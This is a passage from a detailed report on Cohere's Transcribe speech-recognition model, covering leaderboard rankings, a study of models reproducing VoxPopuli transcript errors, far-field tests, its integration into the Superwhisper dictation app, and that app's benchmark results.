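Wei Chu, a speech researcher, pointed out in a comment that both suppliers of the private sets also sell training data to companies that make speech models. Hugging Face had asked the suppliers not to sell these particular recordings, but it accepted that similar data could still give a customer an advantage. The default ranking therefore leaves the private sets out, though users can choose to include them.

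When they do, Zoom Scribe v1 rises from fourth to first and the leader on the public sets drops one place, according to the review in gmagazine. The review does not give Transcribe's position. Zoom's rise is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a small change to the tests put it ahead of Transcribe. It is also better evidence than recalculating the ranking with one set removed, because the recordings were new to everyone.

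### Repeating the benchmark's mistakes

The most direct criticism of Transcribe's scores came in August, from researchers at the voice AI company Hume. A benchmark treats its reference transcript as correct even where it is wrong, so a model can lose points for transcribing the audio accurately and gain them for reproducing patterns it has learned from the benchmark. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) introduced tests for this in July, and *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 11 open models, including Transcribe.

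The researchers concentrated on VoxPopuli, which is known for its faulty transcripts. They ran four models on the recordings and flagged every place where all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. This produced 1,113 likely mistakes, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a sample checked by hand, people had also corrected 93% of the flagged mistakes.

The researchers then counted how often each model wrote the mistake instead of what the speaker said. Transcribe did so 30% of the time, more than any other model, compared with 18% for Parakeet V2 and 2% for Whisper Large v3. Of the 483 mistakes that people had marked by hand, Transcribe reproduced 253, or 52%, compared with 8% for Whisper. The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli were also the six that repeated its mistakes most often.

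For example, many speakers in the European Parliament begin with "Thank you, Mr President", but VoxPopuli's transcripts often leave the thanks out. In the researchers' sample of such clips, Transcribe always left it out. When they cut the audio to the opening words, Transcribe included the thanks 94% of the time. So the model could recognize the phrase, but something in the rest of the clip led it to omit the thanks.

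Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird give a stranger example in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. A speaker mentions "one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Transcribe produced the same phrase. Nobody would say that, and a model would be unlikely to produce it from context alone.

In another test, the researchers silenced a number in the recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. Transcribe produced the missing number in 18.5% of VoxPopuli clips, but in only 7.4% of clips from June 2026 parliamentary recordings, which were too new for any of the models to have trained on. It also repeated 12% of transcript mistakes on the new recordings, compared with 30% on VoxPopuli.

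The researchers reduced this behaviour in two ways. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each clip cut the rate from 30% to 6%. They also compared the encoder's internal numbers for clips ending in VoxPopuli audio with those for clips ending in an audiobook, and found a consistent difference. When they removed this difference from one layer of the encoder, Transcribe repeated only 4% of the mistakes. It then scored worse against the official transcripts but better against the corrected ones.

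A rough calculation suggests this could affect the ranking. If 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's transcripts are wrong and Transcribe repeats 30% of those mistakes, its WER on that test set is about 0.9 points lower than if it had transcribed those words correctly. That lowers its average over eight test sets by about 0.1 points, twice its lead over Zoom. Zoom may benefit in the same way, since its VoxPopuli score is even lower, but the study covered only open models, so there is no way to tell. The effect is too small to change the order of Transcribe and Whisper, which trails by 2 points.

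None of this shows that Cohere trained on the test recordings. The company says it checked its training data for overlap. In the public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but the models did not repeat more mistakes for those speakers. Lebryk and colleagues list several other possible causes. For instance, a developer might train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. The amount of training data may also matter. Most of the models that repeated many mistakes were trained on less than a million hours of speech, and Transcribe was trained on half a million. Qwen3-ASR, trained on about 40 million hours, repeated mistakes far less.

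The behaviour probably won't affect people dictating at home, for example by deleting their thank-yous. When a synthetic voice unconnected with the parliament read the correct sentences, Transcribe reproduced the benchmark's mistakes less than 2% of the time. Its VoxPopuli score therefore slightly overstates its accuracy.

Hugging Face, which worked with Hume on the public account of the study, has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the leaderboard. It shows how often each model repeats VoxPopuli's mistakes and how often it switches between spellings that sound the same, such as "anyone" and "any one", to match the expected transcript.

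### Speech from across the room

Most of the recordings in these tests come from microphones near the speaker. Speech recorded from farther away is harder to transcribe. The voice is weaker at the microphone, so the noise in the room is relatively louder. Echoes off the walls also arrive slightly late, which blurs one syllable into the next. Cohere added background noise to Transcribe's training recordings, but its technical post does not mention echoes.

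In Superwhisper's July announcement, James wrote that Transcribe had topped "the new Hugging Face leaderboard for far-field audio launched this month". He did not name the leaderboard or give a score.

He almost certainly meant the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face and the acoustic simulation company Treble Technologies. It opened on 9 June (Newsfile, 2026), so "this month" seems to be a slip. At the launch, Treble Technologies (2026) named Cohere among the companies interested in the project, and the submission form on its *ASR leaderboard* lists Transcribe as a model that works without extra setup. The first-place ranking is hard to confirm afterwards because the order changes whenever someone adds a model.

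The test starts with 2,000 samples of speech recorded without echo. Software then calculates how each would sound in one of 14 furnished rooms, from a small bathroom to a restaurant, with up to three sources of noise. The explainer *FFASR Leaderboard* lists four conditions that count towards the ranking. One is the original clean speech. In the other three, the voice is more than 14 decibels louder than the noise, 8 to 12 decibels louder, or less than 6 decibels louder. Submitters never see the test recordings, which makes this ranking harder to game than the public English one.

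In the noisiest condition, the word error rate is consistently several times higher than on the same speech without the simulated room. All the rooms in the test are simulated, although the leaderboard includes a separate check against laboratory measurements. The test does not yet include people talking over each other.

Ranking first here would matter more for recording a meeting with a laptop in the middle of the table than for ordinary dictation, where the microphone is usually within arm's reach.

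### Which models had passed Transcribe by July

Transcribe led the English ranking for about five weeks, until IBM released Granite Speech 4.1 2B, which scored 5.33%. Codesota's *Speech-to-text* (2026) shows that by 22 May Granite was first and Transcribe was tied for second with the cloud service Pulse Pro.

Two more open models had passed it by late July. Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* reports an average of 5.04%, and OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B* reports 4.87%. Neither number can be set directly against Transcribe's 5.42%, because by then the leaderboard had stopped running TED-LIUM. TED talks are fairly easy, so leaving them out raises a model's average. The review in gmagazine recalculated the older scores over the remaining seven sets. The same calculation for Zoom, from Cohere's table, puts it just ahead of Transcribe:

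| Model | Eight sets | Seven sets, without TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B | not reported | 4.87% |
| ARK-ASR-3B | not reported | 5.04% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 5.33% | 5.65% |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | 5.80% |
| Transcribe | 5.42% | 5.84% |

The new leaders were therefore further ahead than the headline numbers show. ARK beat Transcribe on six of the seven sets, and MOSS beat it on five. Transcribe kept the best score on the AMI meetings, at 8.15%, compared with 8.37% for MOSS and 8.79% for ARK.

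Some of MOSS's lead would probably disappear on a user's own voice, because OpenMOSS says it fine-tuned the model on the training portions of the leaderboard's own datasets. Those portions don't include the test recordings, but they teach the model the test's accents, subjects and transcription habits. MOSS also handles only English, and ARK lacks Portuguese, Greek, Arabic and Vietnamese, all of which Transcribe covers.

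TED-LIUM also served as a check on models' other leaderboard scores. Its licence forbids commercial use, so Srivastav and colleagues expected companies to avoid training on it. A model that did well on every other dataset but poorly on TED-LIUM would have looked suspicious. The public English average no longer includes TED-LIUM, so it has lost that check.

### Where the 5.35% came from

James called Transcribe "one of the top-ranked models" on the leaderboard, which was fair, and did not claim that it was still first. He gave its average word error rate as 5.35%, not 5.42%, and did not explain the difference.

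The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face changed how it counts mistakes and rescored the model. OpenMOSS says that the leaderboard's scoring now merges compound words. If the reference has "healthcare" and the model writes "health care", ordinary scoring counts a substitution and an insertion, even though the transcription is correct. Merging the two words removes both errors. A change like this lowers most models' WER slightly.

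Transcribe's scores seem to have changed between March and June. Its VoxPopuli result in March was 5.87%. In the June leaderboard scores that Lebryk and colleagues used, the six best models on VoxPopuli, including Transcribe, all fell between 5.4% and 5.8%.

The average of all eight sets would have to fall by only 0.07 points to reach 5.35%, which is plausible. If James's number left out TED-LIUM, the average would have to fall from 5.84%, and a drop of about half a point is a lot for a change in how software treats compound words. So 5.35% is probably an eight-set average from between March and July, after the new counting began but before TED-LIUM was removed.

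James also wrote that the WER "drops to 1.25% on clean audio". This is the March score on LibriSpeech clean, which consists of people reading audiobooks aloud, so it does not mean that someone dictating in a quiet room will see one mistake in 80 words. Superwhisper tested the version in its app and got 8.4%, according to its *Cohere · Runs on your machine*.

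## July 2026: The partnership and its business reasons

James's post appeared on 28 July 2026. The next day Superwhisper released version 2.17.0 of its app, in which its *Changelog* (2026) lists Transcribe as "generally available". BetaKit reported the partnership the same day, after interviewing Nico DiPlacido, Superwhisper's "head of go-to-market" (sales and marketing).

A user downloads Transcribe from Superwhisper's model library and selects it as the voice model. The shortcut, the clean-up step and the pasting work as before. In December the library held 15 voice models, nine of them local, according to Superwhisper. The "fully Canadian" stack in the announcement is therefore one combination of settings that the user has to choose in an existing app, rather than a new product from the two companies.

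### What the partnership added

Superwhisper did not need a partnership to offer Transcribe, because the Apache 2.0 licence already let anyone put the model in a paid app. Several competitors had added it without one. By 30 March, four days after Cohere released the model, FluidVoice had it in a test version of its dictation app. The developers had compressed it from 4 gigabytes to 1.7, and they told users it was a little slower than Parakeet but very accurate. Whisper Memos added it to every plan in April, according to its *New Transcription Model* (2026), while Superwhisper charges for it. VoiceInk's *Local Models* lists Cohere among the models its users can run on a Mac.

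Superwhisper was about four months behind its quickest rival. It gained mostly publicity from working with Cohere. The partnership between two Toronto AI companies made the news, which a new entry in an app's release notes rarely does. Cohere also promoted the app when it released the successor model on 7 December, telling readers they could use the model in "your favourite voice dictation apps" and naming Superwhisper first, followed by Handy and Spokenly.

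DiPlacido also told BetaKit of a plan to connect Superwhisper to Cohere's workplace deployments, so that the app could draw on a user's work data when writing a dictated email. Cohere's main workplace product is North. It has a chatbot that answers questions about an organisation's records, and it can find a file from a general description, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere launches its North AI productivity platform into general availability* (2025). Early customers included Dell and the Royal Bank of Canada.

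With such a link, someone might dictate "tell Priya when the supplier contract runs out", and the app could look up the date and write it into the email. Transcribe could not do this by itself, so the lookup would have to happen in the language model that rewrites the transcript. The planned link is therefore separate engineering work from the model that Superwhisper added in July. James did not mention the link in his post, BetaKit gave no date for it, and the changelog had listed nothing like it by 27 November.

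Neither James nor BetaKit mentioned a payment, a share of revenue or any exclusivity. Superwhisper owes Cohere no licence fee, and Cohere could not have promised it sole use of a model that anyone could already download and resell. Superwhisper also worked with other suppliers, and in March it made a cloud model from ElevenLabs available to all its users, according to its changelog. Cohere and Superwhisper may still have agreed private terms for the marketing or for the link to North.

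### Which model is the default

The two accounts of the announcement differ on Superwhisper's default local model, which matters commercially because many people never change an app's default settings. BetaKit reported that Transcribe would "eventually" replace Parakeet as the baseline local model. James wrote that Parakeet "stays the default download only because it covers more languages" (25, compared with Transcribe's 14).

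Strictly speaking, both can be true, since James described the app in July and BetaKit described a plan. But the reason James gave would not go away with time. Transcribe would still have 14 languages unless Cohere added more. The totals also hide how little the two lists overlap. The models share only nine. Parakeet V3 adds 16 others, such as Swedish and Ukrainian, but lacks Transcribe's five non-European languages. Neither model suits everyone, and a Japanese speaker who accepted the default in July would have had a model that could not transcribe Japanese. (Superwhisper is not consistent about Parakeet's total. The changelog gives 25 languages, but Superwhisper's list of voice models gives 24.)

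Superwhisper changed its advice within a month. On 19 August, in *Introducing the S1 family of models*, DiPlacido (2026) recommended new models under the heading "the new defaults for dictation". For offline use, he recommended Transcribe with S1-mini, a small Superwhisper language model that cleans up the transcript on the user's device. For cloud use, the recommendations were two more of the company's own models, S1-Voice and S1-Language. The app's actual settings changed the next day, when an update brought new "default modes and models", but the changelog does not name them.

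By November, Superwhisper was calling Transcribe "our first pick for on-device" in its setup guide and suggesting Parakeet for people who dictate in several languages. Parakeet was also the only local option for Windows computers with ARM processors. The company's advice therefore largely matched BetaKit's prediction.

For many new users, though, neither model was still the default. Since 20 October, new modes have started with S1-Voice wherever cloud models are allowed. According to Superwhisper's *Quickstart*, the first mode the app creates on a Mac uses cloud models. A new customer who wants to run Cohere's model on their own machine has to switch to it in the settings.

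### Why Superwhisper wanted the model

DiPlacido's main reason was the model's accuracy for its size. He told BetaKit that dictation involves "a little bit of a song and dance between speed and accuracy", and that Transcribe had a very good error rate for a model that could run on consumer hardware. James said that stopping to fix a wrong word uses up most of the time the user saved by talking. At the error rates in Superwhisper's own test, a 200-word email would have about 17 mistakes with Transcribe and 21 with Parakeet V3.

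Superwhisper had received at least one customer request for the model, posted on its feedback board on 8 April under the title *Local transcription using cohere-transcribe-03-2026*. The user relied on Parakeet and wanted better accuracy and faster processing of long recordings. Transcribe was more accurate than Parakeet but much slower.

The other reason was sales to businesses. The shift DiPlacido described, from 80 to 90% individual revenue to 40% enterprise revenue, implies that business revenue grew fast, although BetaKit gives no amounts. If individual revenue stayed flat and the rest had always come from businesses, business revenue would have to reach roughly three to six times its earlier level to make up 40% of the total. If individual revenue grew too, business revenue grew even more.

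Superwhisper had been preparing for these customers for months. It added company logins on 8 April and, a week later, a setting that lets an organisation control how long the app keeps recordings. In July, Superwhisper's *Blog* (2026) described how the chief executive of Holiday Extras, a travel company with 900 people, was giving the app to everyone there who uses a keyboard. According to DiPlacido, the partnership was a way to reach more such customers. That is plausible, because Cohere already sells to banks, telephone companies and governments, and their buyers are more likely to have heard of Cohere than of a small dictation app. But neither company has named a customer that came to Superwhisper through the partnership.

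### Why Cohere wanted the app

Cohere earns nothing directly when a Superwhisper user downloads Transcribe, but the app helps the company reach people who would never download a model from Hugging Face or write code to run one. Cohere sells to organisations and had no dictation app of its own, so an existing app was the quickest way to put its speech model on ordinary laptops.

Cohere had been open to such partnerships from the start. In the spring, BetaKit asked product manager Cassie Cao how Transcribe compared with Granola, an app that takes meeting notes. Cao answered that such companies generally don't build their own models and that Cohere could potentially work with them. Superwhisper only partly fit that description, because it already had its own cloud speech model but had not made a local one.

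Dictation also suits what Cohere sells. According to BetaKit, the company says it wants to make useful AI for the workplace rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. People can use dictation for everyday office work such as writing emails and giving instructions to software. If the link to North is built, dictation could also give employees a reason to use Cohere's paid platform.

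Cohere said little about its motives in July, and the case above rests partly on what it did later. Its March announcement had not mentioned personal dictation, but its December post about the new model included "Ready in your dictation app" among the six points at the top. By then, dictation had evidently become part of how Cohere marketed its speech models.

### The dictation market in 2026

AI coding agents gave dictation a new use. A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software from written instructions. These instructions are often long and informal, and agents can usually follow clumsy sentences, so many developers find speaking easier than typing. Superwhisper connected its app to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April, and to OpenAI's Codex in May. Superwhisper explained in July that, with these connections, the app notifies developers when an agent has finished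 and lets them speak the next instruction.

The dictation market is crowded, partly because open models have made the hardest component free. In November the designer Matt Birchler released an app that transcribes and cleans up speech entirely on the user's device. He built it largely to get one that worked exactly to his taste, and wrote in *Dict* (2026) that "the world is not short on dictation apps." Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are also working on voice input, according to The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished*.

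James called Superwhisper "the most popular dictation app" but gave no figures. BetaKit called Wispr Flow, made by the American company Wispr, the market leader. Tanay Kothari and Sahaj Garg founded Wispr in 2021 and spent years working on wearable devices and "silent speech", a way to control a computer without making a sound. Neither succeeded, and they turned to dictation about two years before the Cohere partnership.

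In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Wispr was in talks to raise money at a $2 billion valuation, according to Briefs' *Wispr Is In Talks To Raise At A $2 Billion Price Tag* (2026). BetaKit still described the company as having been in talks when it covered the Cohere partnership. The deal, for $280 million at the $2 billion valuation and led by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, became public on 17 August. Nine months earlier, investors had valued Wispr at $700 million.

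Wispr said its revenue had grown by more than 150% in each of the last four quarters. Compounded over a year, that would be about 39-fold growth, which roughly fits Menlo's figure of over 30-fold. The Next Web quoted an outside investor, Michael Ashley Schulman, who warned that such growth is easy from a small base and hard to keep up once the early enthusiasts have signed up. Counts of Wispr's business customers ranged from more than 10,000 to 100,000, perhaps because people were counting different things.

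Menlo was betting on more than dictation. Its partner Matt Kraning told Garfinkle (2026), in *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation*, that "dictation is how you get in the door". Kraning expects people to pay to avoid typing, which would put Wispr in competition with meeting tools and other office software. Superwhisper also planned to go beyond dictation. It wanted to draw on work data through Cohere and told BetaKit that it would expand its meeting feature.

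Superwhisper had far less money to spend on this, if Made in CA's *Voice-to-Text Software* correctly describes it as profitable and "bootstrapped", meaning that it grows on its own revenue rather than investors' money. That would help explain why a free model appealed to the company, but the page is a directory entry with no accounts, so it is weak evidence.

### Canto, Wispr's own model

Wispr, by contrast, used its funding to build its own speech model, Canto. It previewed the model on the day it announced the funding and introduced it fully on 17 September. Wispr's *Our Series B, and what it means for you* promises that in the hardest conditions, such as wind, music or a strong accent, errors will fall from more than 30% of words to between 5 and 10%. The Next Web pointed out that this meant the existing product got more than 30% of words wrong in those conditions.

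Wispr's *Canto* (2026) describes how the company trained its model of the same name. Wispr started with a model already trained on millions of hours of speech and text. It first trained this model one word at a time on recordings with correct transcripts, much as Cohere trained Transcribe. Then it added reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own output. Canto produces several transcripts of the same recording, and software scores each against the correct one. If the transcripts contain one, two and three mistakes, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely, even though none is perfect. This is closer to real use than learning one word at a time, because a model writing a transcript has to build on its own earlier words, including the wrong ones.

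Wispr tested Canto on ten hours of English dictation from more than 2,300 of its users who had agreed to share their data. Canto made fewer mistakes than models from Google, OpenAI, AssemblyAI and Deepgram. On another three hours of especially difficult recordings, it came second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Wispr considers too slow for live dictation. On public recordings of people reading aloud, Canto tied for first place on one dataset and did not lead on the other two.

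The main test includes dictation, an advantage over the Open ASR Leaderboard, which has none. But it may favor Canto because the recordings come from Wispr's own app. Wispr kept the speakers in the test out of the training data, but if it trained Canto on other users' dictations, the model would still have learned what people typically say to the app and how their microphones sound. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the recordings are private. Wispr also left Transcribe and Superwhisper's models out of the comparison. In Superwhisper's own September results, Wispr Flow had a word error rate of 8.7%, slightly worse than Transcribe's 8.4%, but those results may predate Canto.

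Wispr has to pay for researchers and computing power, and it depends on customers agreeing to share their recordings, but it can tune Canto for its own users, such as those who mix Hindi and English and expect the result in Roman letters. Superwhisper got a model trained on half a million hours of speech without paying for the training. But its rivals can use the same model, so Transcribe alone gives customers little reason to choose Superwhisper over FluidVoice or VoiceInk.

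The contrast is also less sharp than it appeared in the July announcement. Superwhisper's own speech model, S1-Voice, was out of the experimental stage by April, and DiPlacido says the company trained the S1 models on synthetic and public data, without collecting recordings from its customers. Superwhisper was therefore doing much the same as Wispr in the cloud, but relied on Cohere for on-device speech recognition.

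## How Transcribe runs inside Superwhisper, and what the company measured

Cohere's published version of Transcribe takes up about 4 gigabytes, but the Superwhisper download is 1.3 gigabytes. The app uses a quantised version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. This saves disk space and memory but makes the parameters slightly less exact.

### Two billion parameters in 1.3 gigabytes

Cohere's version uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. Superwhisper's uses 4 bits:

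$$2 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{16}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 4\ \text{GB} \qquad\qquad 2 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{GB}$$

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. To make the most of them, the software divides the parameters into small groups and fits a separate scale to each group. Suppose the parameters in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values cover that range in steps of 0.05. For a parameter of 0.12, the nearest value is 0.10, which is number 8 counting from zero, so the file contains an 8. When the app needs the parameter, it calculates

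$$-0.30 + 8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

No parameter in this group can be off by more than 0.025.

The file also stores the lowest value and the step size for each group. With 64 parameters in a group and 16 bits for each of these two numbers, that adds half a bit per parameter. In *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime*, T0mSIlver reports 4.52 bits per parameter for another speech model converted with groups of 64. At that rate, Transcribe would take about 1.1 GB. The rest of the 1.3 GB is probably parts of the model kept at higher precision, though Superwhisper doesn't list them. FluidVoice's version takes 1.7 GB because it uses 6 bits.

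Saving memory matters more than saving disk space, because the model shares memory with the user's other open programs. OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, a set of versions of the model for a different program, needed up to 5.12 GB of memory at 16 bits and 2.49 GB at 4 bits. Superwhisper has not published an equivalent figure.

Quantisation barely changed the speed in OpenASR's test. On the graphics processor of an Apple M1, transcribing an 11-second clip took 11% of the clip's length at 16 bits and 10% at 4 bits. Chatbot models usually gain more from quantisation because they read all their parameters from memory for every token. Transcribe has over 90% of its parameters in the encoder, which runs only once per clip.

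The loss of accuracy is harder to establish. Superwhisper (2026) says that 4-bit precision "costs a little accuracy", but it has not published results for the full-precision model in the same test. OpenASR found no difference on its 11-second clip, which is too short to show much. Better evidence comes from a 4-bit version of Cohere's Arabic model, listed by the model-hosting company FriendliAI. On 1,009 clips from Saudi podcasts, its transcripts differed from the full-precision model's by 1.89% of words. Some of those words may have been wrong in both versions, so quantisation added at most about 1.9 points to the error rate, and probably less. That version used a different 4-bit method, so the result is only a rough guide to the loss in Superwhisper.

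### Macs, Windows and the iPhone

On a Mac, Superwhisper runs Transcribe with MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning library. On Apple's own chips, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. MLX is designed to use this shared memory, so the graphics processor doesn't need a second copy of the model.

MLX supplies general operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. The free library mlx-audio uses them to build Transcribe's encoder and decoder, and Cohere lists it among the ways to run the model. Its documentation explains how to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and Neywa Labs' *mlx-audio 0.6.8* describes a package for building the library into Mac and iPhone apps. Superwhisper may use this library or its own code; the company doesn't say which.

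Parakeet V3 runs on a different part of the same chip, the Neural Engine, using software from Argmax. Some of its speed advantage over Transcribe may therefore come from the hardware and software, not only from its lighter decoder.

Older Macs with Intel processors can't run MLX, so Superwhisper hides the model on them. On Windows, Transcribe needs a graphics processor that supports Vulkan. Superwhisper describes the model as running "through MLX" on both Mac and Windows, but MLX has no official Vulkan version and Superwhisper's Windows guide mentions only Vulkan, so the Windows app probably uses other software. The company has published no speed or accuracy results for Transcribe on Windows. The guide recommends a cloud model for anyone whose graphics processor can't run Transcribe. In OpenASR's test, the 4-bit version took two and a half times as long on the M1's main processor as on its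 graphics processor.

It is unclear whether Superwhisper can run Transcribe on an iPhone. Superwhisper includes it in a table of models that run locally "on your Mac, PC, or iPhone", but the more detailed guide to voice models lists only macOS and Windows for it. The same table also wrongly lists Transcribe as supporting more than 100 languages, when it supports 14. The App Store notes for version 3.1 of the iPhone app list "Cohere Realtime" without specifying where it runs. Transcribe can't show words as the user speaks them, so Cohere Realtime may be a different model.

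### What the app does around the model

Loading more than a gigabyte of parameters takes time. At first, if the model wasn't already in memory, the user had to wait for it to load after speaking. Since 6 August, according to Superwhisper's changelog, the app has started loading Transcribe as soon as recording begins. The model can then be ready by the time the user finishes a sentence.

Transcribe must be given the language in advance, so Superwhisper added automatic detection on 4 August and improved it twice by mid-October. The company has not explained how the detection works. In one common method, a small separate model identifies the language from the audio and passes the result to the main model. That would let a bilingual user switch languages between emails without changing the setting, but it wouldn't help much with a sentence that mixes French and English.

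Transcribe also tends to invent words when nobody is speaking. Superwhisper has skipped short silent clips since 6 August and has removed silence from recordings by default since 3 September. Cohere recommends this kind of protection. Superwhisper has not reported how often invented text still appears.

S1-mini, the language model that Superwhisper recommends pairing with Transcribe offline, adds 462 megabytes to the download. DiPlacido reports that in the company's test on 7,519 examples, S1-mini got 94.8% of tokens right and wrote email addresses exactly right in 92% of cases. So even with a perfect transcript, about one in twelve dictated addresses would need fixing.

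### The vocabulary wrapper

Names are a particular problem for Transcribe because Cohere documents no way to specify them in advance. In July, James wrote that Superwhisper had paired the model with Superwhisper's "vocabulary wrapper", which "teaches it the names, terms, and jargon you actually use", and that as a result Transcribe "now gets it right the first time".

Superwhisper's *Vocabulary* describes two tools, replacements and vocabulary words. Replacements are fixed rules that the app applies to the finished text. If Transcribe keeps writing "Pria", the user can have the app change it to "Priya" every time. But a rule that changed "prior" to "Priya" would also turn "prior notice" into "Priya notice". Vocabulary words are meant for such cases. The user adds "Priya" to a list, which the app sends with the audio as hints for the voice model.

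It is less clear what happens to those hints with Transcribe, and Superwhisper has not disclosed how the wrapper works. *Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) names two main methods of handling custom vocabulary. One is keyword prompting, which gives the model the terms as text before it starts transcribing. A model generally needs training to use such a prompt, and Transcribe's documented prompt covers only the language and punctuation.

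Keyword boosting raises the scores of words on the user's list as the decoder chooses each word. Suppose Transcribe has written "send the draft to" and gives "prior" a probability of 50% and "Priya" 20%. If the software triples the score of any listed word, "Priya" rises to 60, and Transcribe writes it instead of "prior". The decoder doesn't need retraining. A larger boost catches more names, but it also makes the app more likely to write "Priya" when the user said "prior". Durmus and colleagues found that prompting and boosting both helped significantly and reached similar accuracy in large systems.

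Another possibility is to correct the text afterwards by replacing words that sound like a listed term. VoiceInk's *Vocabulary* says VoiceInk does this on the user's device. Superwhisper's wrapper could use boosting, correction or both. The company also hasn't published Transcribe's results without the wrapper, so outsiders can't tell how much the wrapper helps.

Superwhisper advises users to keep the list short. Too many words can confuse the voice model, and the list can also affect punctuation and language detection.

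### The August benchmark

On 2 August, four days after adding Transcribe to the Mac app, Superwhisper tested the model on eight sets of English recordings using a Mac with an M4 chip. Superwhisper ran each clip through the app itself, so the results include any effect of the 4-bit version and the app's other settings. The average word error rate was 8.4%. For clips of 8 to 15 seconds, about the length of a short dictation, the text arrived a median of 0.45 seconds after the speech ended.

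The company tested cloud services on the same recordings. It called ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe directly over the internet, and read Wispr Flow's raw transcripts from the Wispr app. The figures are word error rates, except in the last row:

| Recordings | Transcribe | Parakeet V3 | Scribe v2 | GPT Transcribe | Wispr Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 7.4% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
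| Common Voice, Australians reading | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous speech | 18.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Earnings-22 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Earnings-22, with vocabulary | 13.8% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| LibriSpeech other | 2.2% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Loquacious, varied conversation | 5.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
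| Terms that sound like common words | 8.9% | 15.1% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| Average | 8.4% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Delay | 0.45 s | 0.07 s | 0.86 s | 0.79 s | 1.28 s |

Transcribe was the most accurate local model in the app. Whisper Large v3 Turbo, the best of the Whisper models, got an average of 10.9% of words wrong. Superwhisper (2026) also keeps the older Whisper Large v2 for existing users, which got 15.4% wrong and took 1.75 seconds. Superwhisper's own cloud model, S1-Voice, had the lowest error rate overall, 6.6%. DiPlacido says S1-Voice's text usually appears 0.32 seconds after a dictation of under half a minute, which makes it slightly faster than Transcribe on an M4. The other cloud services were slower.

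Superwhisper combines accuracy and delay into a score out of 100. Any delay under one second earns full marks for speed, which makes up a quarter of the total. For these models the score is

$$\text{score} = 75 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{WER}}{30\%}\right) + 25$$

This gives Transcribe a score of 79 and Parakeet V3 a score of 73. The score doesn't reflect that Parakeet is more than six times as fast, which is reasonable for a short email. But the difference would be noticeable on an hour-long recording, which would take Transcribe about two and a half minutes and Parakeet about 30 seconds at the average speeds in the test.

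The published M4 runs are still from 2 August and used an early version. Superwhisper later made Transcribe faster and improved its handling of long recordings on 20 October, fixed a crash in Cohere models on 5 November, and reduced the memory used by local models on 19 November.

### Spontaneous speech

Transcribe did worst on spontaneous speech, with an 18.5% error rate. This set is probably the closest to dictation, because the speakers make up their sentences as they go, with pauses and restarts. Parakeet V3 did clearly better, and even Whisper Large v2 was slightly ahead at 17.7%. At these rates, a 200-word email would have about 37 mistakes with Transcribe and 27 with Parakeet, even though the overall averages favor Transcribe.

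On the other seven sets, Transcribe averaged 6.9%, compared with 7.3% for Scribe v2 and 7.7% for GPT Transcribe. A free model running on a laptop beat two leading cloud services on most of the material, and fell behind in the overall average because of a single set.

Superwhisper has not explained the poor result. Microphone quality is unlikely to be the main cause, because volunteers also recorded the Australian set, where Transcribe got only 2.8% of words wrong. However, those volunteers were reading sentences aloud. Transcribe may be leaving out repeated words and false starts that the reference transcript includes. Each omission would count as a deletion, although most people would want those words removed from an email. Or it may be inventing words during pauses, which would be much worse. Separate counts of deletions and insertions would help settle this, but the results give only the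 total.

### Why 8.4% and 5.42% are not comparable

Superwhisper's 8.4% is higher than Transcribe's 5.42% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but the two tests have only three sets of recordings in common:

| Recordings | Leaderboard, March | Superwhisper, August |
|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 8.15% | 7.4% |
| Earnings-22 | 10.84% | 8.0% |
| LibriSpeech other | 2.37% | 2.2% |

The 4-bit version in the app scored better than the full-precision model on all three. Quantisation doesn't normally improve accuracy, so the tests must differ in some other way. Superwhisper may have used a sample of the recordings, or prepared the transcripts differently before counting mistakes. The comparison therefore can't show how much accuracy the 4-bit version loses, but it gives no sign of a large loss.

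The higher average comes from Superwhisper's other sets, especially the spontaneous speech and the recordings full of unusual names. The leaderboard instead uses easier material, such as TED talks and the cleaner LibriSpeech recordings.

The same problem affects Superwhisper's results for the faster M4 Max. Transcribe had an error rate of 8.7% and a delay of 0.18 seconds on that chip, but the company used only three of the eight sets. The M4 averaged 8.3% on the same three. Almost all of the 0.4-point difference comes from the earnings calls with vocabulary, where the results for names also changed.

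### Whether names come out right the first time

Two of Superwhisper's tests give the app a list of names and terms to expect. One uses earnings calls, and the other uses sentences in which the terms sound like common words. On the M4, Transcribe's recall (the share of these terms it got right) was 69.1% for the earnings calls and 68.6% for the sound-alike terms.

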